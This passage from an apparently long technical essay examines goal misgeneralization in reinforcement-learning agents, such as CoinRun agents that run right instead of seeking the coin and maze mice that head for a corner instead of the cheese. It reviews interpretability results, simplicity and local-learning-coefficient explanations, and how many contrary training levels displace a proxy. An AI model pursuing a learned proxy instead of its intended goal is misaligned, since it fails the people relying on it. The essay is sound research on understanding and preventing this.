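The source of the attraction to the corner has been harder to find. Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) computed a "top-right vector" from the difference between two versions of a maze, one with a path reaching further into the corner. Adding this vector to the network's activations drew the agent towards the corner. When it was combined with the cheese subtraction, each kept its own effect, so the two attractions are at least partly separate. However, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

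*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels seem to stand for moves. High total activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and in channel 73 with moving right. These moves lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but when it is elsewhere, the same channels often indicate moves along the route to the top right, and the agent still makes them.

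The figures for channel 73 show how this works at decision squares. Among mazes with cheese in the training region and a high total in the channel, the cheese was to the right and the agent went right in 98% of cases. With the cheese outside the region, the agent again went right in 98% of cases, but this was toward the cheese in only 33% and toward the corner in the other 65%. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese in the first.

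An experiment tested the causal effect of channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% when it was unaltered. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upwards. The result is weaker evidence of what the channel represents, because losing almost any upward push would help an agent get from the bottom left to the bottom right. The agent missed the cheese both with and without the channel in 42% of the mazes, so much of its attraction to the top-right corner must come from something other than this channel.

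In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested whether the maze agent is attracted to a place or to a direction, using one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues. In a maze with no cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%, which fits either explanation. They then built a maze in which the agent could go up or left, and left was the way to the top-right corner. The agent went left with a probability of 96%. This favours attraction to a place, so the maze agent and the coin agent seem to have learned different kinds of proxy.

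Trim and Grayston used only a few hand-picked mazes, and the results did not all fit a goal of reaching the corner. In one maze, they put the mouse in the top-right corner with a simple route to the cheese on its left. The mouse had about a 51% chance of moving down and less than a 10% chance of moving left. An agent whose only goal was to reach the corner should have stayed put, and one that went to the corner as a step towards the cheese should have gone left.

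### One goal or several?

Turner and his collaborators interpret these results through shard theory. On this view, an agent learns several goals, called shards, rather than a single goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which the agent earned reward. The network adds up the shards' influences, and the agent makes the move with the most total support. A cheese shard that developed when the cheese was in the top right should be strongest when the cheese is near there, and the statistics from the decision squares fit this well. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a similar mechanism, in which many components each contribute toward a move and later layers combine them.

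If this is right, it is a simplification to speak of "the proxy" as a single goal. The agent did not prefer the corner to the cheese in most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues analysed, and it did not prefer the cheese in many of the others. An explanation has to predict when the agent will go to the corner and when it will go to the cheese.

In a comment under the forum post, Turner also argues against the view that inductive biases only break ties between the policies that earn the most reward. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, going to the corner often misses the cheese, so it earns less reward than going to the cheese. If biases only broke ties, he argues, training would have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, but the trained agent often goes to the corner. Turner takes this to refute very confident versions of the view that training strongly selects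 for goals that maximise reward.

Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the tie-breaking view, arguing that it implies training would nearly always produce a network that memorised its data, an outcome nobody predicts.

Turner's argument works against a theory that chooses among goals stated in a few words, such as "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese". It is less effective against the formula P(f | S), which applies to whole policies and uses only their behaviour on training levels. In those levels the cheese is always in the top right, so heading that way is correct until the last few squares. A policy that goes to the top right and then to any cheese nearby can do as well in training as one that seeks cheese everywhere. The heat maps under the forum post show that this agent almost always finds cheese inside the training region, and its failures come in mazes that training never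 included. The two policies could therefore be tied or nearly tied, and an inductive bias could still have decided between them. But the selected policy would then have a mixture of goals, which isn't what people usually mean when they say that training favours the simplest goal.

Another reply does not rely on the 5 by 5 agent. When the cheese was always in the top-right square, going to the corner and going to the cheese fit training equally well, as did going to the coin and going to the right-hand end in CoinRun. Turner accepts that the agent trained this way simply learned to go to the corner square. Mini and colleagues left the networks with 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions out of their comparison because these did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, though they give no figures for how consistently this held. This evidence suggests that a single proxy is a fair description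 when nothing in training separates the goals, and that the mixture appears when some training levels do.

The fixed-corner agent is the cleaner test of how ties between goals get broken, while the 5 by 5 agent shows what happens when the tie is imperfect. Evidence about one agent does not automatically apply to the other. For example, the cheese-tracking channels were found in the 5 by 5 agent, which had to locate cheese within a region of up to 25 squares. The fixed-corner agent never had to do this and may have no such channels.

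### What each explanation has to explain

The simplicity explanation works for CoinRun only if a policy that keeps going right has a shorter description than one that steers towards the coin. In the fixed-corner maze, only the destinations differ, so a fixed location must be simpler to specify than a visible piece of cheese. The 5 by 5 agent is harder to explain by simplicity, because "go to the cheese" fits all of its training levels and sounds shorter than "go to the top right, then to any cheese nearby". A simplicity theorist has to show, using a measure chosen beforehand, that the second policy is nevertheless simpler for this network, or that many similar mixtures together outweigh the single simple goal.

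Salience does not yet explain why the actor followed no object, although it had the same visual features available as the critic. The maze results also weaken the explanation that the cheese may have vanished when the game shrank the picture. The 5 by 5 agent received pictures of the same size and found the cheese in most mazes, including many where it was far from the training region. The cheese must therefore be visible much of the time, and salience theorists still need to explain why one network learned to use it and the other went to a location.

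Testing the early-learnability explanation requires evidence about when the agents learned each goal, which the finished agents can't provide. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests, as "a wild guess", that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and that later training on the cheese never fully removed this habit. But going to the top right stays useful in every training maze, so there would be little pressure to remove the attraction whether it came first or last. A better test would save copies of the network throughout training and repeat the decision-square analysis on each. If early learning matters, the attraction to the corner should appear before the attraction to the cheese, and runs in which the agent happened to find the cheese by sight earlier than usual should end with a weaker attraction to the corner.

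## Was the adopted goal the simplest one available?

We can check whether the coin and maze agents adopted the simplest available goal without watching them play, but we have to write out the rival policies and choose a way to measure their simplicity.

### Four short programs

Each program below turns the current picture of the game into one action. In CoinRun, the two candidates might look like this:

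```
move_right(picture):
    hazards = find_hazards(picture)
    return safe_move(RIGHT, hazards)

go_to_coin(picture):
    hazards = find_hazards(picture)
    coin = find_coin(picture)
    if coin is not in view:
        return safe_move(RIGHT, hazards)
    return safe_move(direction_to(coin), hazards)
```

A program that goes right and one that goes to the coin both have to find hazards and get past them. The coin-seeking program also needs a coin detector, a check on whether the coin is in view, and a way to steer toward it. Because the coin is often off the screen at first, it needs a rule for what to do until the coin appears, and going right is the natural rule when the coin has always been at the right-hand end. The coin-seeking program therefore contains all of the go-right program. "Go to the coin" isn't a longer goal than "go right", but a policy that pursues it in CoinRun will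 be longer in almost any language.

The two maze programs are much more alike:

```
go_to_corner(picture):
    walls, mouse = read_maze(picture)
    target = TOP_RIGHT
    return first_step(find_path(mouse, target, walls))

go_to_cheese(picture):
    walls, mouse = read_maze(picture)
    target = find_cheese(picture)
    return first_step(find_path(mouse, target, walls))
```

The two programs differ in only one line. Both need `find_path`, which is the hard part because in a maze without loops, the mouse may have to start by moving away from its target. The corner program has a constant where the cheese program has `find_cheese`, so it doesn't need an object detector. This advantage shrinks if small mazes don't fill the picture, because the corner's position then varies from maze to maze and the program has to work it out from the walls.

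The programs bear out adamShimi's objection to jbkjr and Langosco that reaching a maze corner is much more complex than always moving right. A policy that goes to a corner has to take different actions in different mazes, so the maze proxy isn't simple in terms of actions. If it's simpler than seeking the cheese, that must be because its target is simpler. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two cases in 2022, calling "move right" a directional proxy and the maze corner a location proxy.

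adamShimi also conceded that the relevant comparison is between the corner and the cheese. In that comparison the path-finder cancels, as shared bits do in the formula for the odds between two policies. What remains is a smaller gap than in CoinRun, so cheese-seekers should turn up more often among mice trained with the cheese in the corner than coin-seekers do among CoinRun agents.

### How the yardstick changes the ranking

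Most of the complexity is inside the functions that the pseudocode calls by name. Suppose a language already has commands for detecting objects and finding paths, so a program only has to name its target. If the language numbers the squares of a 25 by 25 maze, picking one of the 625 takes about 9.3 bits. If it has names for eight kinds of object, picking cheese takes 3 bits. The cheese goal is then simpler by 6.3 bits, and with a = 1, cheese-seekers should outnumber corner-seekers by about 80 to 1.

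If the same language has a word for each of the four corners, naming one takes only 2 bits, and the corner is favoured by 2 to 1. If the language has no object detectors, the program must specify how to recognise cheese from pixels, and the corner's advantage is much larger, though all three languages are reasonable.

Another measure of simplicity is the number of features a policy uses. Moving right uses only the hazards, while seeking the coin uses the hazards and the coin. Both maze policies use the walls and the mouse. The cheese policy adds the cheese, and the corner policy may have to add the edges of the maze, so the two may tie. Counting features also treats them all as equally simple, which they aren't for a convolutional network. Such a network can detect yellow anywhere in the image with a filter that has few weights, but it needs later layers to recover absolute position.

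| Yardstick | Moving right or seeking the coin | Going to the corner or seeking the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, with object detectors built in | Moving right is simpler | Depends on how the language names squares |
| Program length, starting from pixels | Moving right is much simpler | The corner is probably simpler |
| Number of features | Moving right needs one fewer | The corner needs one fewer or the same number |
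| Parameter volume | Moving right is probably simpler | Unclear without a measurement |

In CoinRun, the ranking of goals by simplicity hardly depends on how we measure simplicity, so the simplicity explanation makes a clear prediction, which is correct. In the maze, it makes no clear prediction until we choose a measure.

### Measuring volume around a trained network

Parameter volume removes the choice of a programming language, because the network itself takes the language's place. Nobody can survey all the weight settings of a large network, but researchers can explore the neighbourhood of a trained one. Starting from the trained weights, they ask how much of the surrounding space keeps regret within a small amount ε of its current value. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

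V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so a low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost as well. In the simplest case, regret rises quadratically in k directions and stays flat in all the others, and λ is k/2. An LLC of 100 is thus comparable to having 200 directions in which the weights must be right.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to description length. Like Marty and colleagues, they consider a two-part message that contains a model, followed by n pieces of data encoded using it. A model that fills a large volume gets a short code because the sender can specify its weights less precisely. They prove that, with a suitable code, the whole message exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n if some setting of the network exactly matches the source of the data.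 A difference of 1 in the LLC therefore corresponds to a difference of log₂ n bits in message length, or about 10 bits when n is 1,000.

They also tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed each model until its error had risen by a set amount, then compared the amount of compression with the estimated LLC. Models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to a straight line over much of training. This is good evidence that LLC estimates track description length in language models, but it doesn't show that they do so in agents trained by reward.

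### Trading regret against complexity

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes an ideal learner. This learner doesn't settle on a single set of weights but spreads its belief over all of them, giving more to those with less error. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing error with regret. After n episodes, a weight setting w receives belief in proportion to its prior weight times

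e^(−n × Gₙ(w))

where Gₙ(w) is the regret of w as estimated from the n episodes. The estimate needs a correction, because an agent's data depend on the policy that collected them. Elliott and colleagues count an episode more heavily if w was more likely to produce it than the policy that actually did, and less heavily if w was less likely to.

The free-energy formula comes from adding up the belief in a neighbourhood. Suppose the lowest regret there is G. Every setting in the neighbourhood then carries the factor e^(−nG). Settings with regret more than about 1/n above the minimum add little, so the rest of the sum is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total:

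F ≈ n × G + λ × log n

The learner prefers the policy with the lower free energy. Suppose one policy has more regret than another, by δG, but a lower LLC, by δλ. The simpler policy is ahead until n reaches the value at which

n / log n = δλ / δG

and the better policy is ahead from then on. This gives an exchange rate between reward and complexity, which the compression theory of Marty and colleagues lacks. But the rate depends on an arbitrary unit. Paying 10 points for a coin instead of 1 multiplies every regret by 10 and brings the switch forward, although the game is the same.

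Elliott and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example of a simpler policy beating a better one. That description fits training in which a few levels penalise the proxy. In ordinary CoinRun and the fixed-corner maze, the proxy did as well in training as the intended goal, so δG is zero and there is no switching point. The simpler policy is favoured at every n, by a margin that grows with more training of the same kind.

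The theorem covers only games in which each action has a predictable result, and for policies that aren't optimal it needs a further condition on the noise in the regret estimates. It also describes the ideal learner, not gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues consider the relationship between the two an open problem. Their experiment tests a weaker prediction, that the LLC should rise whenever training moves an agent from one stable policy to a better one.

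### A mouse in an open grid

Elliott and colleagues simplified the cheese maze used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse moves around an 11 by 11 grid with walls only around the edge. The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, less about 2% for each extra step. In the main experiment of the revised paper, from November 2026, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, it was in the corner in about a third of episodes. The network has roughly 200,000 weights and was trained with REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and has no critic.

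Training usually passed through three phases, with fairly rapid changes between them. In the random phase, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the corner phase, it took a shortest route to the corner, passing through the cheese if possible. In the cheese phase, it took a shortest route to the cheese. The table gives the average LLC in each phase, with standard deviations in brackets.

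| Phase | Revised paper | Earlier version | Earlier version, measured only with the cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28 (6) | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| Corner | 126 (47) | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| Cheese | 329 (85) | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

At each phase change, regret fell and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The order is the same in every column, but the values aren't stable. The figure for the cheese phase fell from 562 to 329 between versions that used slightly different mixtures and discounts.

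The revised experiment had 25 runs that differed only in their random seeds, and 23 of them went through all three phases. Runs with other mixtures sometimes skipped the corner phase. In the earlier version, Elliott and colleagues had chosen the settings that most often produced both changes. When the discount was only 1% per step, some runs that had the cheese in the corner about half the time didn't reach the cheese phase within 5 billion steps. So the sequence is common under favourable settings, but these agents don't always follow it.

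The reliability of the LLC figures depends partly on how they were estimated. The weights moved at random from their trained values but were pulled back towards those values and towards low regret. The estimate is the average rise in regret during this process, multiplied by 1,000. An LLC of 329 therefore means that a cheese-seeking mouse lost about 0.33 points per episode when its weights moved, in a game where the best possible average is about 0.86. The corner policy lost 0.13 points and the random policy lost 0.03.

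A loss of 0.33 is large, and the theory defines the LLC in the limit as the loss approaches zero, so the estimates are safer for comparing how robust the policies are than as exact values. A good policy may also have a higher LLC simply because it has more reward to lose. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC was a linear function of regret and rejected this with p ≈ 0.0001, but the test doesn't rule out a curved relationship.

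The total size of the weights, by contrast, rose steadily during training, within a range of 70 to 77, with no steps at the changes of phase. Measuring simplicity by how small the weights are would not have revealed the phases here.

### A longer description but a simpler policy

The mouse that trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares is puzzling because its policy sounds longer than "go to the cheese". The policy in the corner phase also sounds longer, since it amounts to "go to the corner, but pass through the cheese if it's on the way", yet its LLC is less than half that of the cheese policy.

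This is probably because the corner policy uses only two of the four moves and needs the cheese's position only when the cheese is straight above the mouse or straight to its left. The cheese policy uses all four moves and must compare the mouse's position with the cheese's in every square. So a policy that takes more words to describe can take less precision to build. A simplicity theorist needs to show that this is true for the 5 by 5 mouse, and the same measurement on that agent's network would test it directly.

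### Why the corner phase lasted so long

The free-energy formula also predicts when an agent should switch from the corner policy to the cheese policy, but this prediction fails if n is the number of episodes. When the cheese can be anywhere, the corner policy misses it 71% of the time, and its regret over the whole mixture is about 0.37. The two policies differ in LLC by about 203. With these numbers, the formula predicts the switch at about 4,600 episodes.

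Each network update used 9,600 episodes, about twice that number. According to an equation that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, the corner phase arrives at around 990 updates, or more than 9 million episodes. An ideal learner would have switched to the cheese policy long before then. Even if the difference in LLC were a hundred times larger, it would switch at about 730,000 episodes.

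The formula is an approximation for large n, so 4,600 is a rough forecast, but approximation error is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold. A different scale for the regret could delay the switch, though nothing about the game suggests one. More likely, gradient descent takes a long time to find the cheese policy even when that policy would be preferable on balance. The LLC may therefore explain the order of the phases but not how long a simple policy lasts.

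### With the cheese always in the corner

The most important measurement for the fixed-corner mouse is in the last column of the table. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLCs of networks trained on the mixture, using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies both have zero regret on these levels, but their LLCs averaged 103 for the corner policies and 246 for the cheese policies. Presumably a network that steers by the cheese needs more precise weights even when the cheese is in its usual place.

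The earlier version gives these figures for 23 networks. The difference between the averages is about four and a half times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. But the cheese policy's standard deviation is 149, so the estimates for many individual networks must overlap. The revised paper reports that these corner-only estimates vary much more than the ordinary ones, both within a run and between seeds, and suggests that better settings for the estimator might help.

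Taken literally, an LLC difference of 143 corresponds to about 1,400 bits when n is 1,000, so the ideal learner would practically never seek cheese after training only on corner levels. If even one in 1,000 agents trained that way did seek cheese, LLC differences could not translate into odds like this. The 23 networks can't be used to test this because all of them had trained on the mixture. Among them, corner-seekers have lower LLCs than cheese-seekers, but that doesn't show how often corner-only training produces each.

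The open grid also resembles CoinRun more than it resembles the cheese maze. With no inner walls, the mouse can reach the corner by repeating two moves, and neither policy needs anything like `find_path`. adamShimi's objection therefore applies here too, because a low LLC for heading up and left doesn't imply a low LLC for reaching a corner through a maze. The cheese also has its own input grid, so detecting it adds almost no complexity. Most of the measured difference must come from steering, whereas an agent that sees only pixels would also have to learn to detect the cheese. For both reasons, the result supports the claim that "move right" is simpler than "go to the coin" more strongly than it supports the claim that the maze corner is simpler than the cheese.

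### One goal can have many complexities

A goal such as "go to the corner" has no single LLC, even in one game, because an LLC is a property of a particular setting of the weights. The random and corner policies both bring the mouse to the corner, but their LLCs are 28 and 126. The estimates also gradually fell during the corner and cheese phases while the mouse's behaviour stayed nearly the same, apparently because the network came to compute the same moves in simpler ways.

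Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization distinguishes goals from policies, but Elliott and colleagues measured only policies. Whether training also favours simple goals depends on how a network is organised. If an agent had one general planner and stored its target separately, as in the maze pseudocode, changing the target might hardly change the LLC. If it learned a separate set of reactions for each target, the full complexity of those reactions would count towards the LLC.

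The early-learnability explanation also predicts this order of phases. A mouse that moves up and left at random eventually reaches the corner, so it gets some reward in every corner episode that lasts long enough. Steering by the cheese brings reward only once the network can relate the mouse's position to the cheese's. An agent that learned whatever brought reward soonest could therefore go through the same phases with no preference for a low LLC. Elliott and colleagues describe simplicity as the main cause suggested by Langosco and colleagues, but Langosco and colleagues' list of possible causes also includes proxies that bring reward more often.

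A walled maze would be a better place to test simplicity, and the compute needed is manageable, since each LLC estimate in the open grid took about five GPU-hours. An experimenter could train some mice to seek the corner and others to seek the cheese, then estimate both LLCs on levels with the cheese in the corner. Drawing each maze at a random place in a larger picture would vary the corner's position, which should raise the LLC of the corner policy but have little effect on that of the cheese policy. If the cheese policy became simpler than the corner policy, new mice trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner should learn to seek the cheese.

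## How much contrary training data it takes to displace a proxy

When a proxy earns exactly as much reward as the intended goal, even a slight bias can determine which one the agent learns, so the result reveals little about how strong the bias is. Adding training levels where the two goals require different behaviour makes the proxy earn less reward than the intended goal. If a bias toward simplicity favours the proxy, the number of such levels needed to displace it indicates how strong that bias is.

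### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different sets of levels, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured how often each agent reached the end of a test level without collecting the coin. Randomising the coin in 2% of the training levels made this much rarer, and randomising it in more levels made it rarer still. They tried no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might have been enough.

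Fewer than 2% of the levels penalised running right, because an agent that runs right still reaches some randomly placed coins. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested picked up 59% of such coins while mostly ignoring them. At that rate, an agent that runs right would miss the reward in about 800 of the 2,000 altered levels in a set of 100,000. It would still play each of those levels many times in 200 million steps.

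Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, using ten random seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end earned nearly the same reward in test levels whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that they collected misplaced coins only by accident. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to seek coins throughout the level.

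The coin positions came in steps of 10%, so about two-thirds of the coins in that training set were placed before the end. This is a far larger share than 2%, although a level with the coin so near the end differs less from the usual one. The agents also sought coins in places where none had appeared during training. This may be because CoinRun's view scrolls with the character, so a nearby coin looks much the same early in a level as it does near the end.

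### A growing region for the cheese

Maze agents, which see the whole maze at once, transferred much less of what they learned to new positions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed in top-right regions of different sizes. The agents kept using location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer fitted the training data. Langosco and colleagues give the region sizes as 1 to 16, while Mini and colleagues list 15 agents.

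A level contradicts the corner goal when the cheese is not on the corner square. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of the region, this happens in 75% of levels when the region is 2 by 2, and in 96% when it is 5 by 5. These levels penalise a mouse that always goes to the exact corner. But the mixed policy described earlier, which heads for the top right and then for any cheese nearby, loses little or no reward on them, at least until the region covers a good part of the maze. So the experiment doesn't show that a proxy can survive when 96% of the training levels penalise it.

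### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare distinguishing levels much more thoroughly. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The network receives grids of zeros and ones that mark the position of each kind of object.

In the corner game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. In the dish game, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two are in separate places, and reaching the dish ends the episode without a reward. The third game is a version of the keys-and-chests task, in which the proxy is collecting keys.

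The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and other agents trained with no distinguishing levels or only on them. Standard training used PPO on fresh levels drawn from a fixed mixture. Agents trained this way pursued the proxy in the corner game and the keys-and-chests game until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, agents still did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels, so their skills were intact.

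In the corner game, a 1% share of levels with randomly placed cheese amounts to a lot of experience. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 levels with 128 steps on each, which comes to about 1.56 million levels, so 1% is about 15,600. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of such levels, and in others the cheese lay on the way to the corner. The agents still went to the corner, even though doing so lost reward in the thousands of levels that remained.

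The change from one goal to the other was gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent per setting in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agents found the cheese in more of these positions, though some agents still missed it in certain places. The "about 10%" figure is therefore the point where the improvement is nearly complete.

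Thousands of levels that penalised the corner policy did not exclude it. This refutes the strict tie-breaking version of the simplicity account, under which one such level should be enough.

Tie-breaking could account for the thresholds if all policies within some margin of the best counted as tied. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proxy's average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels, so a margin of that size is enough. But the margin would have to be roughly ten times larger in the corner game than in the dish game, although both used the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. Tie-breaking does not explain this difference.

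### Training for longer

If the margin is fixed, more training of the same kind should also change nothing, because the proxy's average loss stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended standard training in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three seeds for each setting. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish. The smaller that share, the less the extra training helped.

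The total number of distinguishing levels fits this pattern well, as a rough count shows.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Steps of training | Distinguishing levels met | Did the agent give up the dish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,600 | No |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | 11,700 | Yes, gradually |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | No |

The trade-off version predicts this, because the reward that the proxy loses adds up over training while its simplicity advantage hardly grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that longer training narrows the margin within which policies count as good enough. If so, the margin version predicts nearly the same thing.

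But almost any account of slow learning would predict this too. If 0.1% of levels distinguish the two goals and each batch has 256 levels, the agent sees a distinguishing level only about once in four batches. Learning from such rare failures would be slow even if seeking the cheese were no more complex than seeking the dish.

### Choosing the levels with the most regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels and low regret on most others. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore collect distinguishing ones, even if no one has identified the proxy. Once the agent learns the intended goal, its regret on those levels falls and the program selects others.

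Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal form of this method. Suppose an agent's worst-case regret, over every mixture of levels the program could choose, is within ε of the lowest possible. Its return on any of those mixtures is then within ε of the best possible, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original data. This holds because the mixture the agent meets after training is one the program could have chosen.

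They tested two practical versions. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. The other also makes edited copies of the stored levels, moving walls or the mouse's starting square but leaving the cheese where it is. In the corner game, both versions kept the agent from learning the proxy when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. Standard training failed at that share.

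The most effective combination made edited copies of levels and calculated regret from the exact best score for each level. It worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%. At that share, only about 16 of the 1.56 million newly generated levels in the corner game would be distinguishing, whereas standard training failed even with 15,600.

Variations on the editing method confirm that copying was important. When every edited level had its cheese put back in the corner with the usual high probability, the agents did worse. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, the method worked even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

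Choosing the levels with the lowest reward, by contrast, failed. In the corner game, the store filled up with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the agents did not become competent at any kind of level. These mazes made up around 80% of the store for most mixtures, but only 18% of ordinary corner levels. An impossible maze has no regret, because no policy could do better in it. Choosing by regret can also fail if the estimate of the best possible score is poor. In the keys-and-chests game, one version that estimated this score from the agent's own past scores did worse than standard training.

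These experiments make thresholds harder to use as a measure of preference, because the threshold under standard training depends on how thinly the distinguishing levels are spread as well as on how strongly training favours the proxy.

### What an ideal learner would do

A hypothetical example shows how strong a preference for simplicity would have to be to explain these results. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 levels, of which 1,000 (1%) are distinguishing, and each distinguishing level gives an ideal learner one bit of evidence against the proxy, halving the odds in its favour. After all 1,000, the learner would still prefer the proxy only if the proxy had started with an advantage of more than 1,000 bits.

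If a proxy and the intended goal fit the training data equally well, a simplicity advantage of ten bits is enough for agents to learn the proxy about a thousand times as often as the intended goal. A modest difference in simplicity could therefore explain why agents learn a proxy when nothing in training contradicts it, but not why they keep it when 1% of levels do, which would take a much larger difference.

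The free-energy formula allows for much larger advantages, because it multiplies the difference in LLC by the logarithm of the amount of data. The proxy and the intended goal are equally attractive when

α × n × r = δλ × log n

Here α is the share of distinguishing levels, n is the number of levels, r is the proxy's average regret on a distinguishing level, and δλ is the difference in LLC. With 100,000 levels, a regret of 1 and an LLC difference of 50, the threshold is 50 × 11.5 / 100,000, or about 0.6%. The learner selects the intended goal over the proxy only if the share of distinguishing levels exceeds this threshold.

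The trade-off version is therefore consistent with the results that refuted strict tie-breaking. It implies that an agent can keep a proxy despite some distinguishing levels but will abandon it if there are enough of them, and that this threshold falls as training gets longer. But the figure of 50 is arbitrary, and other values give very different thresholds.

| Difference in LLC | Threshold with 100,000 levels | Threshold with 1.56 million levels |
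|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.009% |
| 50 | 0.58% | 0.05% |
| 203 | 2.3% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 0.9% |

With 100,000 levels, someone free to pick any difference from 10 to 1,000 can match any threshold from about 0.1% to 11%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence, because almost any result would fit. The threshold also depends on the arbitrary size of the reward, and it is unclear what n should be when an agent replays the same levels. Elliott and colleagues also point out that changing the learner's prior can delay or prevent a switch between policies.

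Only one value in the table, 203, was measured. It is the difference Elliott and colleagues found between the corner and cheese policies in their open grid. With this value, the formula gives a threshold of 2.3% for 100,000 levels, close to the CoinRun result, but 0.19% for the roughly 1.56 million levels that agents met in the walled corner game. The larger count matches how Elliott and colleagues compare the ideal learner with real training, where n is the number of episodes seen so far.

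The predicted threshold rises to about 0.3% if a corner-seeker loses 0.62 points on each distinguishing level, as in the open grid. The observed threshold was about 10%. Matching it would require an LLC difference of nearly 7,000, and the difference can't exceed the LLC of the more complex policy, which was only 329 in the open grid. The LLCs may well be higher in a maze with walls, but they would have to be about 20 times higher to match the observed threshold.

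So the trade-off predicts the direction of the effects but greatly underestimates how long the proxy lasts. The corner phase in the open grid also lasted thousands of times longer than the formula predicted. In both cases, much of the proxy's persistence seems to come from the way gradient descent learns, and a preference for low complexity explains at most part of it.

### The corner and the dish

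If nobody has measured the difference in LLC for a game, the order of the thresholds is a better test than their size. The corner proxy persisted until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and the dish proxy only until about 1%, so a good explanation should predict that the corner proxy is harder to displace.

The goals can be ranked by simplicity without using the displacement thresholds. A program that seeks the dish is the same as one that seeks the cheese, except for the name of the target. If the network receives one grid for each object, the symmetry is exact, because swapping the weights attached to the two grids turns any cheese-seeker into an equally complex dish-seeker. The corner policy had a much lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the cheese policy in the open grid, which suggests it is simpler. Nobody has measured the LLC of a dish policy or of a corner policy in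 these walled mazes.

However, the symmetry was not exact in the main experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one to encourage agents to rely on the dish, which made the dish the more salient object. No grid marks the corner, and location tends to be harder for convolutional networks to use. Based on salience, the dish should therefore be a stronger proxy than the corner, but the experiments found the opposite.

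Yet salience clearly mattered within the dish game. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added more dish grids, standard training became significantly more likely to produce dish-seekers. The extra grids hold no new information and don't change the reward in any level, so a difference in evidence can't explain the effect. With a single dish grid, even standard training did fairly well when distinguishing levels were rare. That may be partly luck, because an agent that treats the two objects alike and goes to the nearer one will get the cheese about half the time.

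Another weakness of the comparison between the corner and the dish is that a mistake loses the mouse more reward in the dish game. Reaching the dish ends the episode, and with it the chance of a reward. A mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep moving until step 128, and because the discount is only 0.1% per step, it still gets nearly a full point if it wanders onto the cheese later. The threshold in the formula is higher when each mistake loses less reward. This probably explains only part of the tenfold difference, because agents that went to the corner did score poorly on distinguishing levels.

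CoinRun doesn't fit the simplicity ranking. By most measures, "move right" has a larger simplicity advantage over seeking the coin than going to the maze corner has over seeking the cheese, so CoinRun should need more distinguishing levels than the corner game. But CoinRun needed at most 2%, while the corner game needed about 10%. adamShimi raised this puzzle in 2021, and the newer maze results make it clearer.

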